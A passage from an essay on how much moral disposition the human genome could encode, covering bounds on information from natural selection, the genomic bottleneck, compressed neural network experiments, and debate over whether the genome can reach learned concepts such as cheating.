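Hledík and colleagues count only the information that selection has put into the genome. If evolution ran many times from the same start, a site where selection produced the same letter every time would carry two bits, and a site where the letter varied at random would carry none. A disposition that arose purely by accident may take a long description, but it contains no information in this sense.

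Selection needs some individuals to leave more offspring than others, and there is a limit to how unequal they can be. Hledík and colleagues prove that

information gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

Here N is the size of the population, k is 2 when selection acts on both parents, and C measures how much reproductive success varies with people's genes. C is about 0.03 if half the population has genes that give them 20 per cent more offspring than average and the other half 20 per cent fewer. If N is 10,000, the limit is 600 bits per generation. A million generations at that rate would fill a tenth of the human genome. Hledík and colleagues think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong, and therefore inefficient, and some may have reversed earlier changes.

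If selection on social behaviour accounted for 1 per cent of C over the last 10,000 generations, or about 250,000 years, the limit would be 6 bits per generation and 60,000 bits (7.5 kilobytes) in total. Both the 1 per cent and the 10,000 generations are guesses. The total excludes anything our ancestors already had before that period, such as a parent's attachment to its young.

Earlier theorists, beginning with Motoo Kimura in 1961, derived a much lower limit, equal to C. Under the same assumptions, that limit allows 3 bits instead of 60,000. The strength of selection on each gene largely determines which figure is more accurate.

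Suppose one member of a population of 10,000 carries a new gene variant. By luck alone, the variant has a one in 10,000 chance of taking over. Selection could guarantee its success in one generation only if nobody else reproduced. That would gain about 13 bits, but C would also be about 13, so the gain would be about one bit per unit of C. Weak selection, which tips the odds slightly over many generations, can gain up to N bits per unit of C. Strong selection is less efficient because most of its effect is to make the variant spread quickly, and only the final outcome counts as information.

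Weak selection spreads information thinly across many genes. Hledík and colleagues simulated a trait that depended on 1,000 genes, each with a better and a worse variant. Selection raised the average number of better variants from about 500 to roughly 670. Each gene held less than a tenth of a bit, and together they held 88 bits. Writing down a number between 0 and 1,000 takes only ten bits, but the 88 bits measure how unlikely the result would be by chance, not how long it takes to describe. So 60,000 bits might only set the strength of a few hundred traits such as fearfulness, and could encode far fewer moral rules than the figure suggests.

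Selection must also keep removing harmful mutations, or the information decays. If one site in 100 million mutates per generation, strong selection with C at 0.03 can maintain about 2 million bits, or 260 kilobytes. Weak selection on genes that recombine freely could in theory maintain more information than the genome can hold. Hledík and colleagues give no general limit on how much selection can maintain, and they caution that nobody can yet say how much information a real organism's genome contains.

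### Growing a brain from rules

Inherited dispositions have to take the form of connections in the brain, and the human genome is far too small to list all the brain's connections. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains*, Zador (2019) calls this the genomic bottleneck. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons with at least 1,000 connections each. Naming one neuron out of 100 billion takes 37 bits, so a full list would take 3.7 quadrillion bits, about 600,000 times what the genome holds. The small worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, so a table of their connections takes about 90,000 bits, and the worm's genome can hold 200 million.

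The human genome must therefore contain rules for growing the connections. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size, although that grid would not be very useful.

Compact rules can still produce specific behaviour. Zador describes species of deer mice that dig burrows of different lengths and shapes. Pups raised by foster mothers of another species dig like their biological parents. In other cases, animals inherit a framework and learn the details. Human infants can tell faces apart soon after birth, but they have to learn whose they are. Perhaps people similarly inherit a readiness to keep track of who helped whom, and learn from others what counts as help.

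Zador also points out that genomes can be much bigger than ours, as in one lungfish whose genome is more than 40 times as large. He suggests that a small genome may be an advantage, because it favours wiring rules that work in many circumstances over details that suit only one. If he is right, this is a reason to expect inherited moral principles to be general as well as short.

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested the idea with artificial neural networks. A large network learned to recognise images. A much smaller one, representing the genome, took the labels of any two neurons in the large network and returned the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the two networks alternately, then used the small one to build a new large network, which they tested before any training. Each task had ten kinds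 of image, so guessing would score 10 per cent.

| Images | Size of large network compared with small one | Correct before training | Correct after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs | 92 times | 76% | 89% |

These results show that a network can have a far shorter description than a list of its connections. They are evidence against using the size of a brain or language model to measure how complex its abilities are. But the small network that scored 94 per cent still contained 1,973 numbers. At 32 bits each, they take about 63,000 bits, slightly more than the whole allowance for social behaviour in the illustration above. Fewer bits might have been enough, but recognising ten digits is a much easier task than telling a cheat from an unlucky friend. Nobody could state those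 1,973 numbers as a principle, so a compact inheritance need not resemble a rule such as stern judging.

The evidence that compression makes abilities more general is mixed. Shuvaev and colleagues trained simulated animals to run forwards. Without compression, the animals often learned to tumble or slide on their backs, whereas those built by the small network ran normally and adapted faster when gravity was increased by half. But a network built to recognise digits was slower to learn to recognise clothes than one that started from scratch. When the task changed from photographs to house numbers, inheriting the layers that detect simple visual features sped up learning, but inheriting the layers specific to the photographs slowed it.

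None of the tasks was social. The method also fed what each large network learned back into the small one, whereas DNA doesn't transmit what parents have learned. So the experiments show that abilities can be inherited in compact form, but not that evolution could have found the same solutions.

### Concepts that the genome cannot locate

An inherited rule about cheats would need some connection to the brain's concept of cheating. Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley, argued in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that DNA can't provide one, because each brain forms such concepts from its own experience and stores them in places that nobody could predict at conception. The position of the eye's nerve cells is predictable, so development can connect a circuit to them. On his account, it could produce an innate detector for cute faces, but not one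 for thoughts about death, cheating on your partner or somebody trying to cheat you.

If Turner is right, Cosmides and colleagues' special procedure for finding cheats can't be innate in the form they describe. People would have to build it during childhood out of something simpler.

Turner argues against the idea that concepts end up in roughly the same place in every brain, where a circuit could access them. The brains of people born blind are organised very differently. A circuit wired to the usual location of the concept of a person would miss it, yet blind people care about others. A reader of his essay objected that the layout of a brain may reveal little about how it works. Turner treats his argument as strong evidence, not proof. He first put the chance that the genome directly accesses several such thoughts at under 4 per cent, then at 8, and finally at 3.

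Another reader suggested that the genome might identify a concept by examples. It could encode a few crude images of trees, and the mature brain could then find the neurons that respond to them most strongly. The examples would only have to fit the concept of a tree better than any other concept. Turner thought this possible in theory but doubted that it would work in practice.

Byrnes, in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety* (revised in 2026), suggests how crude innate signals could train reactions to learned concepts. His clearest example is the gosling, which follows whatever suitable object it sees between 13 and 16 hours after hatching. He proposes that a simple innate detector responds to anything roughly like a mother, including a boot or a box. During those three hours, the detector's signal trains a second circuit to recognise the object in view. The training then stops, and the second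 circuit makes the gosling follow only that object.

Byrnes offers this as a plausible sketch, not an established fact about geese. He adds that the sexual aversion between children who grow up together might work similarly. Turner doesn't object to imprinting, since it starts from something the animal sees. They therefore agree that the genome doesn't need to define "mother", which is what matters for description length. A rough detector, a time limit and a means of learning are enough.

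It is less clear how many such signals people have. Turner and his collaborator Quintin Pope deny that human values are a complicated set of inborn drives. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* also divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers it, but describes the steering signals as far more diverse and elaborate than the rewards used to train AI. Some of these signals may come from inside the body. Another of Turner's critics pointed out that animals regulated hunger and responded to danger long before they had a cortex, so learned concepts could attach to these older systems. Each additional signal makes the inherited part longer.

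### Short principles or short signals

A small genetic budget is equally compatible with the view that people inherit a few compact principles and the view that they inherit a few crude signals, from which experience builds complicated values. The first section raised the second possibility, in which a process with a short description produces values that need a long one.

Suppose a baby finds crying unpleasant and smiles pleasant, and inherits nothing else of moral importance. She learns that teasing her brother makes him cry and that sharing sweets makes people smile. By adulthood she may care about tact, loyalty and the fate of characters in novels, in ways that depend on who cried and who smiled as she grew up. Very little DNA might be enough to encode the two inherited responses, but a full account of her adult values would fill many pages. *The power of associative learning and the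 ontogeny of optimal behaviour* (2016) gives this picture some support. It argues that inherited predispositions and simple learning from rewards can together produce very effective behaviour without any reasoning, though it says little about social learning.

The two views predict different mistakes. If people inherit the principle "avoid sex with your siblings", someone's aversion to a childhood companion should disappear when they learn that the companion is unrelated, but if a crude signal trained the aversion, it should persist. The studies of kibbutz classmates and stepsiblings favour the signal explanation. Cushman's volunteers also reacted to something cruder than the belief that they were doing harm, since their blood vessels constricted when they hit a fake leg. But nobody has comparable evidence for fairness or property, so people might still inherit principles about those.

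People born blind provide another test. If the sight of faces trained sympathy, they should have less of it or acquire it differently. An inherited principle that applied to the concept of a person wouldn't depend on sight. In the discussion of Turner's essay, his side took it as obvious that blind people are no less moral. That counts against any theory in which a single visual signal alone trains sympathy, but not against one in which voices and touch can also train it.

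Genetic studies could help if they found a very specific effect. One of Turner's readers proposed looking for a gene that changed only how people think about seeking power. Such a gene would suggest that DNA can influence individual concepts, however indirectly, but it would be hard to show that the gene had no other effects. Ordinary heritability is much weaker evidence. *The heritability of human values* criticises Turner and Pope's theory from the standpoint of behaviour genetics, which studies how far genes explain the differences between people. But mathematical ability is heritable too, and that does not suggest that the genome contains algebra. Genes that affect how quickly or in what way people learn could make values heritable without specifying any of them.

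Agreement between societies doesn't show which view is right either, because people everywhere could learn the same lesson. Pope argued that people would come to fear death even without an innate fear of it, because dying prevents them from getting almost anything else they want. Likewise, children in every society discover that others resent broken promises. Better evidence would come from testing whether people with very different experiences give the same verdicts in situations new to all of them. Their verdicts should agree if they inherited principles, but vary with their upbringing if they inherited crude signals.

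Researchers can't assign children to foster parents for an experiment, as they did with deer mice, but they could compare adopted children with both their biological and adoptive families. A resemblance to the biological family would count as evidence for an inherited principle only if it appeared in particular moral verdicts, not just in how anxious or sympathetic the children were in general.
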